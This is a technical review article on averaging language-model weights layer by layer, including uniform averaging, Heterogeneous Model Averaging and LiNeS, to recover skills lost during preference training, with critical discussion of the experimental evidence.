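# Layer-wise averaging of model weights to keep skills after preference training

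## The lost skills and the averaging remedy

Layer-wise averaging combines two versions of a language model, saved before and after a stage of training, by mixing their weights in proportions that differ from layer to layer. It is mainly used to counter the loss of skills during preference training, which teaches a model to give the answers people prefer. This training often makes models worse at things they could already do, such as translating or answering questions about a passage. Researchers call the loss the alignment tax. Layer-wise averaging grew out of a simpler remedy that uses a single proportion for the whole model.

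### From pretrained to aligned model

A language model splits text into chunks called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It produces an answer by repeating this prediction (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. Each token enters the bottom of the stack as a list of numbers. In every layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, and a final step after the top layer turns the numbers into probabilities. Every layer has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Lower layers are those near the input, and upper layers are those near the output.

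Training usually runs in three stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces the pretrained model. Instruction tuning on example conversations teaches that model to follow requests, giving the starting model, θ0. Preference training then turns the starting model into the aligned model, θ. Each symbol stands for the full list of a model's weights, and the difference θ − θ0 is the update.

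Preference training often relies on a reward model, a separate network that learns from human comparisons to score answers. Three methods matter here:

- **Rejection sampling fine-tuning.** The model writes many answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the model trains on the winners before the next round begins. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, used 2,048 prompts a round and 32 answers to each.
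- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO).** This method needs no separate reward model. It trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, taking the starting model's probabilities as the baseline.
- **Proximal policy optimisation (PPO).** The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the weights in small steps towards higher scores. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

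The umbrella term for such training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, though DPO involves no reinforcement learning in the strict sense.

### The OpenLLaMA test bed

The alignment tax is the difference between the starting model's and the aligned model's scores on the same tests of other skills. Lin and colleagues measured it with OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 26 layers and about three billion weights. They chose this model because it took little compute to train and because its pretraining data was public, so they could test a remedy that reuses that data. They first tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and then ran preference training on human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. They mainly used rejection sampling, with DPO and PPO as checks.

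They tested three skills. For common sense, they measured accuracy on the question sets ARC, RACE and PIQA, though RACE comes from English exams and tests reading at least as much as common sense. For reading comprehension, they used SQuAD and DROP, scored by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer. For translation, they used French-to-English news text, scored by BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation.

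As preference training went on, reward rose while performance on reading and translation fell steadily. Performance on common sense improved at first and then declined.

### Averaging with one ratio

Uniform averaging mixes each weight of the starting model with the matching weight of the aligned model:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ

The averaging ratio α is the aligned model's share in the average. At α = 0 the formula returns the starting model, and at α = 1 it returns the aligned model. For example, if a weight was 0.50 before preference training and 0.70 after it, α = 0.2 gives a mixed weight of 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.54. Preference training raised this weight by 0.20, and the mix keeps a fifth of that increase.

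The procedure requires two models of the same shape. It has a reasonable chance of working because one model was trained from the other, so matching weights still play similar roles. It needs no further training, and it produces a single model of the same size that takes no more compute to run. The formula can't be used to predict how the averaged model will behave, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Keeping a fifth of the update may keep much more or much less than a fifth of its effect on reward, and a different fraction of its effect on translation.

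A trade-off curve shows the result, with reward on the horizontal axis and a retained skill, such as translation, on the vertical axis. Each value of α gives one point, and the points trace a path from the starting model (low reward, high skill) to the aligned model (high reward, lower skill). In an invented example, the starting model has reward 1 and translation score 30, and the aligned model has reward 3 and score 24. A straight line between them passes through reward 2 and score 27. A mix with reward 2 and score 29 lies above that line, so it has lost less skill than a proportional exchange would require. Other remedies have their own settings, such as the strength of a penalty, and trace their own curves. One remedy beats another where its curve lies further up and to the right. The best attainable points, which no available model can beat on one measure without doing worse on the other,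 form the Pareto front.

Lin and colleagues drew such curves for a range of remedies:

- early stopping, which halts preference training after fewer rounds
- L1 and L2 penalties, which charge the model for moving its weights away from θ0
- low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which confines the update to a compact form with far fewer adjustable numbers
- knowledge distillation, which penalises differences between the model's outputs and those of the starting model
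- a KL penalty of three different strengths, tested with PPO

All of them reduced the tax, and all of them cost reward. Uniform averaging had the better curve against nearly every one.

The closest competitor to averaging was experience replay, which mixes pretraining text back into preference training. Replay scored higher on reading comprehension but lower on common sense and translation, even with four times as much replayed text as preference data. Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed sample, at most 1.6 billion of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens, was still too small to cover every skill.

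They recommend α = 0.2 as a default and report that it lowers the tax without hurting reward. This claim is surprising because the mix is four-fifths starting model, and their curves otherwise show a trade-off between reward and skill. The general pattern also held for Zephyr-7B-β, a model built on Mistral-7B, where uniform averaging again gave a strong trade-off curve. However, these results are from 2023 and 2024, on small models, with a handful of settings for each competing method.

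Lin and colleagues also did not plot a lower learning rate, which sets a smaller size for each training step, as a remedy in its own right. They tried three rates and used the largest for their main rejection sampling runs. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, studied the effect of a lower rate in supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers. When they taught the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model to use software tools with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model did 1.03 percentage points worse on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of its old skills. Their experiments did not involve preference training, but rejection sampling also trains by imitation, on selected answers, so part of the skill loss in the OpenLLaMA test bed may have been avoidable during training.

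### The tax in 2025 and 2026

Preference training can still reduce the skills of models more capable than OpenLLaMA. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on harmlessness data and averaged scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, code and mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 76.86 to 71.44, a loss of 5.42 points, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 1.49 points after the same training. Both models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the newest systems, but they show that the size of the loss depends heavily on the model.

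The loss of general skill also depends on the preference data. Kim and colleagues kept only 5% of the pairs, avoiding those that the starting model already judged very confidently, those whose two answers differed greatly in length, and those whose wording resembled the general tests. Llama's loss shrank to 0.93 points, and its accuracy at telling preferred from rejected answers rose by 10.82 points, compared with 8.67 with the full dataset. A random 5% cut the loss to 1.08 points, so most of the saving in general skill came from training on less data. Careful selection mainly improved the preference result, since accuracy rose by only 7.00 points with the random subset.

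The training method may also affect how well a model keeps its old skills, although the evidence is disputed. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserves old skills better than supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on the new task, because it settles on solutions closer to the original model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise reports less forgetting from methods that train on the model's own outputs. Joshi and colleagues reply that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can retain skills about as well as one such method when the experimenter chooses settings with retention in mind.

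Standard benchmarks miss some of the skills that models lose in tuning. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions on tasks that reward unpredictability. Asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models favoured 7 far more strongly than the pretrained model did. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that could see the model's probabilities, the largest pretrained model lost 15 more rounds per hundred than it won, while Meta's chat version lost 50 more than it won. In a small poetry contest, human judges rated a poem by the pretrained model most original on all four topics, though they never found its poems the most pleasant. When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, however, some of the large tuned versions spread their choices more evenly than the pretrained model.

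Averaging θ0 and θ can restore only what was lost between them, so it matters which training stage removes this variety. Studies disagree about which stage does. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of a set of factual questions. All ten amounted to the same answer on 1.0% of the questions for the pretrained Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for its chat version. In a separate model family with checkpoints saved from different training stages, Liu traced most of the change to DPO, but a model trained with the Tulu 3 recipe showed almost no such change.

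In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two lines of the open model Olmo 3 and measured how much the answers to a prompt differed in meaning. The line trained for long reasoning lost 62% of the pretrained model's variety at instruction tuning and another 4% at DPO. The general-purpose line lost 38% and then 23%. Some of this loss did little harm because the lost answers were wrong. On one coding test, only 38% of the drop remained when they compared just the correct answers.

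More varied training data, the natural remedy to try, may not be enough. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the sameness is already latent in pretraining. When they fine-tuned a pretrained Llama on a small set of instructions that included one food metaphor for each of five topics, the model didn't use the food metaphors and kept calling time a river. It adopted an odd metaphor for time only when the training set contained five to seven copies of it.

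On present evidence, better data and gentler settings shrink the alignment tax, but nobody has shown that they remove it in general. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) describes the tax as a design choice that careful data curation can eliminate. However, Amin uses the term for a conflict between reasoning and truthfulness scores as pretrained models grow, so the result does not show that better data prevents losses during preference training.

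Averaging is therefore still needed, and recent results with a single mixing ratio are encouraging. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) mixed pretrained models with their chat versions, a wider span than the step from θ0 to θ. The paper focused on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On a hard knowledge test, accuracy rose in three of seven chat versions and fell in four, while calibration worsened in all seven. In Google's Gemma-3-12B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.02 to 0.53.

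Intermediate mixes recovered part of that loss, and for the 12- and 27-billion-weight Gemma models the best mix also beat the chat version's accuracy by more than four points. The main experiments blended weights along an arc (spherical interpolation) instead of the straight line in the formula above, but straight-line mixing gave a similar pattern. The drawback was that toxic output increased as the mix moved towards the pretrained model.

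Uniform averaging gives every layer the same ratio. Lin and colleagues found that layers at different depths respond differently to averaging. They used that finding to develop Heterogeneous Model Averaging, which divides the layers into groups and searches for one ratio per group using only preference-training data. Hu and colleagues later proposed separate ratios for separate layers as a next step.

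## Averaging one group of layers at a time

Lin and colleagues found that depth matters by averaging one third of the network at a time. Averaging the lower layers appeared to improve both reward and the other skills, while averaging the middle or upper layers gave different trade-offs. Experiments on single layers in other networks help explain why the choice of layer matters, but not all of them suggest that the lower layers are the safest to average.

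### The three-part experiment

Lin and colleagues divided the 26 layers of OpenLLaMA-3B into an input part (layers 1–8), a middle part (layers 9–17) and an output part (layers 18–26). In each test they mixed one part with the same part of the starting model and kept the aligned model's weights in the other two. Let θ[j] and θ0[j] stand for the weights of part j in the aligned model and the starting model. When the test averages part i, part j of the mixed model is

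- αθ[j] + (1 − α)θ0[j], if j = i
- θ[j], if j ≠ i

As α falls from 1 to 0, the chosen part returns to the starting model. The other two parts keep their full update, so none of the curves reaches the starting model. For example, α = 0.2 on the input part leaves 8 layers with a fifth of their update and 18 layers with all of it, for an average ratio of about 0.75. Uniform averaging with α = 0.2 removes far more of the update.

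Averaging usually raises the aligned model's scores on other skills but lowers its reward. Averaging only the lower layers (the input part) raised both, an effect that Lin and colleagues call "magical".

The gain in reward is the surprising part of this result. The starting model earns less reward than the aligned model, so restoring some of its weights should lower the reward. If the gain is real, some of the changes that preference training made to the lower layers reduced the reward. Lin and colleagues attribute the gain to a wider variety of low-level features, which both kinds of task can use. A simpler possibility is that preference training barely changed the lower layers, which would explain why averaging them does little harm but not why it raises the reward.

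The size of the gain is hard to judge because Lin and colleagues show the results as curves without error bars. They also scored reward on answers of up to 196 tokens that the model sampled at random, so repeating the test would give somewhat different values. A small gain in reward could be due to chance.

Lin and colleagues repeated the test on versions of OpenLLaMA they had aligned with DPO and PPO, and averaging the lower layers again gave the joint improvement. These tests used the same pretrained model and skill tests as the original experiment, so they are not independent confirmations. The result is also less surprising for DPO than for rejection sampling, because DPO does not train directly on the reward model's scores, which leaves more room for some other change to raise them.

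Zephyr-7B-β, which its developers aligned with DPO, is a better check because the pretrained model, the training run and the judge were all different. Lin and colleagues measured helpfulness with PairRM, an open model that compares two answers to the same prompt. They found similar trends when they averaged different parts, and again presented the results as curves. They also had GPT-4 judge Zephyr models, but only to compare Heterogeneous Model Averaging with the unmodified model, so that comparison doesn't show the effect of averaging each part separately.

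Together, these tests support the claim that the lower third of the network can move back towards the starting model with little or no loss in performance when the upper two-thirds stay fully aligned. Methods that mix every layer but mix the lower ones more heavily, such as the depth-based schedule LiNeS, depend on this also being true when the upper layers change. The three-part experiment doesn't test that, because it moves only one part at a time.

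### Averaging a single layer

Other researchers have studied how layers interact during averaging, mostly in networks that have nothing to do with preference training. Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, took pairs of networks with the same design but separate training runs. A half-and-half mix of two such networks often performs badly even when both originals perform well. The usual measure of the damage is the barrier, which compares the loss of the mix (its error, so lower is better) with the average loss of the originals A and B:

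barrier = L(½A + ½B) − ½[L(A) + L(B)]

Two networks, A and B, have linear mode connectivity when the straight line between their weights crosses no barrier of higher loss. Adilova and colleagues defined a layer-wise version, in which they average only one layer and take all the others from either A or B. They disregarded differences of up to about 2%, which can arise from randomness in training.

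Their main experiments used ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The two networks differed in the order of the training data, the random initial weights, or the data itself. In every case, averaging the whole network produced a barrier, but averaging any single layer did not.

The result mostly held for language models too. Adilova and colleagues trained pairs of small GPT-like models with 12 layers on Wikipedia text, and also tested pairs of Pythia models, an open family, with 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Most layers had no barrier, but there were two kinds of exception:

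- **Some lower layers.** In the GPT-like models, barriers appeared in some of the lower layers when the two models had different initial weights and a low learning rate.
- **The last layer.** Some models use one shared set of weights to turn tokens into numbers at the bottom and numbers into token probabilities at the top. In a GPT-like pair with this design, the barrier at the last layer was as large as the barrier for the whole network. It was less pronounced without the sharing, but the smaller Pythia models, which do not share these weights, still had a substantial barrier there.

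If averaging single layers is harmless but averaging the whole network is not, the damage must build up as more layers are averaged. Adilova and colleagues traced this in ResNet18 by adding layers to the average one at a time, first from the bottom up and then from the top down. The barrier appeared when they added the middle layers, not the lowest or highest ones. Averaging randomly chosen layers, and blocks of four, five or seven neighbouring layers, confirmed that position mattered more than the number of layers. VGG11, another image classifier, behaved similarly. However, at a low learning rate with different initial weights, the lower layers of ResNet18 also lost their connectivity.

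This partly agrees with Lin and colleagues' result, since the lower layers of ResNet18 were usually safe to average. Other networks in the same paper behaved differently. In vision transformers, which process images with the same kind of layers as a language model, the most sensitive weights were in the early attention and feed-forward steps. In small networks that read handwritten digits, the lowest layer was the only one that noticeably raised the loss when moved towards the other network. Lower layers therefore don't tolerate averaging in all neural networks, and their tolerance may depend on the design and the training settings.

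The location of a barrier also doesn't show which layers are worth averaging. Adilova and colleagues tested this in federated learning, where several devices train their own copies of a model on their own data and share weights. They gave each device a very different mix of image classes. Average accuracy was 91.75% with no sharing, 94.16% when the devices averaged only the middle layers and 92.37% when they averaged everything except the middle layers. Accuracy varied by around 8% between the devices' models, so these three results are practically the same. Averaging the whole network cut accuracy to 24.24%. Leaving some layers out prevented this drop, but which layers were left out made little difference.

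### An example with two weights

A network with two layers and one weight in each is enough to show why averaging one layer can be safe when averaging both is not. The network multiplies its input by w1 and then by w2, and its task is to return the input unchanged. Adilova and colleagues use the loss

L = (1 − w1·w2)²

which is zero whenever the two weights multiply to 1. Two solutions that fit this rule are (0.2, 5) and (5, 0.2). Both are perfect, but they divide the work between the layers in opposite ways. The table starts from (0.2, 5) and averages one or both weights with those of the other solution.

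| Weights averaged | Resulting (w1, w2) | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2, 5) | 1 | 0 |
| Both | (2.6, 2.6) | 6.76 | 33.18 |
| Only w2 | (0.2, 2.6) | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Only w1 | (2.6, 5) | 13 | 144 |

Averaging both weights fails because the product of the two averages is far too large, even though each average is a sensible compromise by itself. Averaging only w2 does little damage, because the small w1 shrinks the effect of the change. Averaging only w1 is far worse than averaging both, because the large w2 multiplies the change by 5.

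Which layer is safe to average depends on which solution supplies the other weight. Starting from (5, 0.2), the results swap, so averaging only w1 gives a loss of 0.23 and averaging only w2 gives 144. Similarly, in the vision transformers, the same averaged layer caused more or less damage depending on which of the two networks supplied the remaining layers. Networks whose loss was less sensitive to small weight changes were damaged less.

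Lin and colleagues always took the layers outside the averaged group from the aligned model. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the reverse setup, in which most layers would come from the starting model and only a few would be averaged. That setup is closer to their recommended default of α = 0.2, which weights every layer mostly toward the starting model.

Adilova and colleagues also proved a general result for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. With all layers but one fixed, the output changes linearly with the mixing ratio, so the squared error follows a convex curve, which never rises above the straight line between its ends. They conclude that averaging a single layer meets no barrier.

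The two-weight example shows how little this guarantees. The curve runs from the original network to a hybrid with one layer replaced, not to the second trained network. Replacing w1 completely gives (5, 5) and a loss of 576. The halfway loss of 144 is below 288, the midpoint of the straight line from 0 to 576, so the theorem holds even though the averaged network is useless. Transformers also contain non-linear steps, which the proof does not cover.

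### Models with a common starting point

Most of the model pairs that Adilova and colleagues tested came from separate training runs, whereas an aligned model is trained from its starting model. They note that different fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model often average well, and Lin and colleagues' curves for uniform averaging show no collapse between θ0 and θ. Barriers are therefore less of a problem in preference training than in these experiments, though the layers still interact.

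A recent study suggests that starting from the same model may not always be enough for averaging to work. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the chat model Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with six methods, adjusting only the attention weights through LoRA, and then mixed the resulting updates in pairs. Mixes between several imitation-based methods showed no loss barrier. But when they moved from RIFT, which weights example answers by whether they are correct, towards DPO, the loss rose from 3.82 to 7.06 and then 8.64. They call this a sharp barrier and conclude that the mixing destroys the solution.

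The figures do not clearly support that conclusion. The final value, 8.64, is the loss of the unmixed DPO model, so the loss was rising towards the level of one of the original models rather than peaking between them. That DPO model was also the most accurate of the six, scoring 93.5% on a test of school mathematics against 87–88% for the others. The loss measured how readily a model gave only the final answer straight after the question, but the DPO model normally wrote out a long solution first. Nikolich and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is sensitive to length. They also mixed two descendants of the same model, while averaging to reduce the alignment tax mixes a descendant with its ancestor.

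### Preference signals in the middle layers

The lower layers might tolerate averaging because preference training does most of its work higher up. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, looked for the location of this work in Llama 3.2 1B, a model with 16 layers, by comparing the pretrained model with its chat version. The test data were 80 pairs of answers from a set of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, Chaudhury measured how much more probable the model found the preferred answer y⁺ than the rejected answer y⁻, given the prompt x:

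margin = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

The main method was activation patching. Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing a text, whereas its weights stay the same from one text to the next. Chaudhury ran both models on the same text, copied one layer's output from the chat version into the pretrained model, and then ran the pretrained model's remaining layers. An increase in the margin meant the copied activations carried some of the preference.

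Copying from the middle layers raised the margin most, with the strongest effect around layer 8 (Chaudhury numbers the layers from 0 to 15). Early and late layers had little effect. At layer 9, copying only the four strongest patterns in the activations had about the same average effect (161.6) as copying everything (160.3). Copying activations that the chat version produced on rejected answers lowered the margin, so the activations seem to carry a direction as well as a general style.

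Chaudhury's second method, a regression, is less convincing. It predicts the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer, and drops layers that predict little. Only layer 8 remained, which Chaudhury takes as confirmation. But its coefficient was −0.18, so a larger distance at layer 8 went with a smaller gain. The regression identifies the same layer but doesn't explain how that layer would produce the preference.

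If preference training does act mainly through the middle layers, averaging could return the lower layers to their earlier way of processing words with little loss of reward, because the middle layers would still steer the model towards preferred answers. This would explain why averaging the input part does little harm to reward, but not why reward rises. Averaging the middle part should then reduce reward the most. Lin and colleagues report distinct trade-offs for the three parts, but they do not single out the middle one in their discussion.

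One small model and 80 pairs of answers are not enough to establish such a pattern for language models in general, and Chaudhury says that other models and data may give different results. The comparison is between the pretrained model and the chat version, so it includes the effects of instruction tuning as well as preference training. The signal at layer 8 may come partly or wholly from instruction tuning.

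A more basic problem is that activation patching does not test weights. The output of layer 8 depends on every layer below it, so copying that output transfers the combined effect of all of them. Suppose training created the preference by changing the weights of layer 2, and the next six layers only made it stronger. Patching would show its largest effect at layer 8, yet restoring the old weights of layer 2 would remove the preference.

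The weak effect of patching the late layers is also puzzling. If the patch covers every token, patching the last layer should make the pretrained model behave almost exactly like the chat version, since hardly any computation remains. A much larger effect in the middle layers could mean that the pretrained model's upper layers respond too strongly to unfamiliar activations.

Research on factual knowledge gives a reason to distrust inferences from activations to weights. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether edits to the weights worked better at the layers picked out by causal tracing, a method that restores activations at particular layers to find where a model stores a fact. Once the analysis accounted for which layer was edited, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success. Editing five layers instead of one did not strengthen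 the link between tracing results and editing success.

Work on safety training shows a similar gap. Wang, Ma and colleagues (*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, 2025) compared activations on safe and unsafe examples in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The two groups barely separated in layers 0–6, began to diverge in layers 7–14 and separated almost completely in layers 15–23. Like Chaudhury's activations, these suggest that the lower layers matter little. Wang and colleagues then used the differences at a chosen layer to set the initial weights for safety fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model answered 96.2% of test prompts safely when they used layer 20, and 95.4% when they used layer 15 or layer 5, even though the groups had barely separated at layer 5.

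The strongest evidence against a purely middle-layer account comes from training the weights directly. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B with most of the network frozen. On Arena-Hard, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, the model won 3.6% of comparisons before DPO and 26.2% after DPO on all layers. Training only the bottom layer raised the win rate to 24.8%, while training only the top layer raised it to 8.2%. Training three layers instead of one made little difference, with 25.3% for the bottom three and 10.4% for the top three.

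When DPO trains only the bottom layer, restoring that layer erases the whole effect of preference training. The bottom layer has to carry the entire change because every other layer is frozen, and it is well placed to do so because all the layers above process its output. Ordinary DPO can adjust every layer, so it may spread the change quite differently. Neither patching nor selective training can show how a fully trained model responds to averaging. That requires restoring the weights and measuring reward and skill again, so for OpenLLaMA and Zephyr the three-part curves are better evidence than any of these studies of location, even without error bars.

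## Ratios that rise with depth by a fixed rule

If moving the lower layers back towards the starting model does little harm, it makes sense to give them small averaging ratios and increase the ratio with depth. *LiNeS* (Layer-increasing Network Scaling; Wang, Favero and colleagues, 2024) increases the ratio linearly, which removes the need to search for a ratio for every layer. It has strong results on image classifiers, but the evidence on language models is much more limited.

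### The formula

For a network with L layers, LiNeS multiplies the update of layer l by

λ(l) = a + b · (l − 1)/(L − 1)

and adds the result to the weights of the earlier model. The first layer keeps a share a of its update and the last layer keeps a + b. As long as these factors lie between 0 and 1, λ(l) is the averaging ratio of layer l. Setting b = 0 gives uniform averaging.

The table shows a five-layer network with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. The last column follows a weight that training raised from 0.50 to 0.70.

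| Layer | (l − 1)/(L − 1) | λ(l) | Weight after LiNeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

On the 26 layers of OpenLLaMA-3B, the same line would give average ratios of about 0.31 in the input part, 0.58 in the middle and 0.87 in the output part, so it would also remove about two-fifths of the middle layers' update.

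The pseudocode for LiNeS gives the factor a to all weights outside the numbered layers, such as the token embeddings. In a language model, these would include the final weights that produce the token probabilities, so the top of the network would move back as much as the first layer does. Anyone applying the rule to a language model has to decide whether that makes sense.

### Results on image classifiers

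The main test used CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text and can sort pictures into named classes without further training. Wang and colleagues took a small version, ViT-B/32, and fine-tuned a separate copy on each of eight tasks, among them recognising car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits. For each copy, the task it trained on was the target and the other seven were controls. They set b = 1 − a, so the top layer always kept its full update and only a could vary.

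The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Its last four rows come from a separate comparison with methods that protect the lower layers during fine-tuning.

| Model | Target task | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 90.5 | 38.0 |
| Fine-tuned, then LiNeS | 90.3 | 48.0 |
| Learning rate rising in a straight line with depth | 90.7 | 46.9 |
| Learning rate halved with each layer down | 89.6 | 46.0 |
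| Lower half frozen | 90.4 | 46.8 |
| Everything frozen except the last layer | 85.6 | 46.6 |

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the control tasks by 10.3 points. LiNeS recovered 10.0 of those points and lowered target accuracy by 0.2. To test whether depth mattered, Wang and colleagues also scaled down the deep layers instead of the shallow ones. Target accuracy then dropped sharply and the control tasks recovered less, so shrinking part of the update does not by itself explain the result.

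Freezing the lower half during fine-tuning came fairly close, at 90.4 and 46.8, so changing the training run gave most of the benefit. LiNeS did better on the control tasks and works on a model that someone else has already trained. However, the comparison favored LiNeS, because its free parameter was tuned for every model while each training method used one fixed recipe.

The result also held on a larger set of 20 tasks, where the edited models kept 99.8% of the fine-tuned accuracy on the target and 97.9% of the pretrained accuracy on the other 19. Recovery was less complete after fine-tuning with LoRA. At rank 128, the largest LoRA update tested, control accuracy had fallen to 41.6, and LiNeS raised it to 46.3. Target accuracy fell from 87.5 to 87.2.

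### Choosing the free parameter

LiNeS needs no search over layers, but somebody still has to choose a. Wang and colleagues chose it separately for each fine-tuned model, using validation data from both the target and the control tasks. They maximised

2 × (target accuracy) + (control accuracy)

with target accuracy measured relative to the fine-tuned model and control accuracy relative to the pretrained one. The control score of 48.0 therefore comes from the same seven tasks that helped to set a. For preference training, the equivalent would be to measure both reward and translation, say, before choosing the schedule, and a skill that nobody thought to measure would have no influence on the choice.

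Giving the target double weight made little difference. Raising the weight from 1 to 5 increased the share of target accuracy retained on the validation data from 99.8% to 100.2% and lowered the share of control accuracy retained from 101.9% to 100.8%.

A test by another group gives some reassurance about unmeasured skills. *Merging Smarter, Generalizing Better* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined eight fine-tuned ViT-B/32 models by adding up their updates, then tested the result on the eight training tasks and on 13 other image datasets. Plain merging scored 69.1% on the training tasks and 51.3% on the other datasets. Uniform averaging, which mixes each model with the pretrained one at a single ratio before merging, raised these scores to 70.5% and 55.4%. Applying LiNeS instead raised them to 74.1% and 58.0%. The paper was promoting a rival method, which resets whole layers to their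 pretrained weights. That method did better than LiNeS on the other datasets (60.9%) but worse on the training tasks (72.8%). Zhang and colleagues also note that LiNeS needs a validation set to find its scale, while they could leave their own setting fixed.

Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with 70 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. They fixed a = b = 0.5, then mixed the edited model with the pretrained one at a range of single ratios. The average trade-off curve was above the curve for uniform averaging on all five altered versions of the test, which included sketches and unusual views of objects. Most of the individual models also showed this improvement. The same kind of comparison would be needed for preference training.

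### Text models and models trained on different rewards

The closest test on text used T5-large, an older model with one stack of layers that reads the input (the encoder) and another that writes the output (the decoder). Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on eight question-answering tasks and repeated the experiment with target and control tasks. This time fine-tuning improved the control tasks, so there was no lost skill to recover. Scaling down the lower layers of the decoder preserved target accuracy and helped the control tasks slightly, but doing the same in the encoder reduced target accuracy.

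They therefore applied LiNeS only to the decoder when they merged T5 models trained on different tasks. Across three merging methods and three sets of tasks, the gain ranged from 0 to 4.5 points. Most current language models have a single stack of layers that both processes the input and generates the output, and it is hard to say whether their lower layers would behave like T5's decoder or like its encoder, where the rule failed.

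LiNeS has also had one test on models trained with RLHF. Wang and colleagues started from LLaMA-2 7B, which they had first fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts using a dataset of 14,900 posts with summaries. They then trained two copies with PPO and LoRA. One copy maximised a reward model of human preferences about summaries, and the other maximised a score for faithfulness to the original post. If τ1 and τ2 are the two updates, the merged model is

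θ0 + w·τ1 + (1 − w)·τ2

where w sets the balance between the rewards. LiNeS then scaled the combined update layer by layer. On 1,000 test posts, the curve with LiNeS lay above the curve without it across the whole range of w. The paper shows this result only as a plot and gives no table of scores.

This experiment merged several aligned models and didn't test whether the method recovers skills lost in preference training. Wang and colleagues measured only the two rewards. They also fixed a = b = 1 to save computation, so the factors ran from 1 in the first layer to 2 in the last. These factors kept the first layer's whole update and doubled the last layer's, so the lower layers didn't move back towards the starting model.

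Enlarging an update that was trained to raise reward may raise reward further, regardless of how the enlargement varies across layers. The experiment lacked a fair control, which would multiply every layer's update by 1.5, the average factor. In a related image test that did include a constant factor, averaging the 70 ImageNet models gave 79.99% accuracy, the best constant factor raised it to 80.17%, and LiNeS reached 80.47%. More than a third of that gain therefore came from enlarging the update, without varying the factor by depth. Enlargement could likewise explain much of the gain in the reward curves, and a larger update might also bring a larger alignment tax.

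### What a straight line leaves out

A straight line always gives the middle layer the average of the first and last ratios. Suppose the best ratios for a five-layer model were 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, because the useful changes from preference training were concentrated in the middle layers. The closest straight line (by least squares) is flat at 0.52, which is uniform averaging. LiNeS would have no advantage over uniform averaging in such a model, even though the best ratio varies greatly with depth. Chaudhury's patching results give some reason to expect this problem in practice, though they are weak evidence about weights.

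A linear schedule also can't set one layer's ratio independently of the others. In Zhu and colleagues' test, where DPO trained only the bottom layer, a schedule with a = 0.2 would remove four-fifths of the entire update.

The shape of the curve matters little as long as the ratio keeps rising with depth. Wang and colleagues tried square-root and quadratic curves when merging image models. When they simply added eight updates, the straight line scored 74.2%, the square root 73.9% and the quadratic 73.8%, against 69.7% for a single factor for all layers. With 20 tasks, the quadratic was best, scoring 64.6% against 63.4% for the straight line.

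A rule that changes the scale in a few steps can also work. In *LARV*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) scaled the updates of image models by 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5, with the smaller factors mostly in the lower layers. Their full method also checks the weights for signs of conflict between tasks, but depth accounted for most of the gain. With one merging method, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.1% using depth alone and to 75.9% using all the signals. The researchers point out that a rule based only on depth can't respond to what is in a particular layer.

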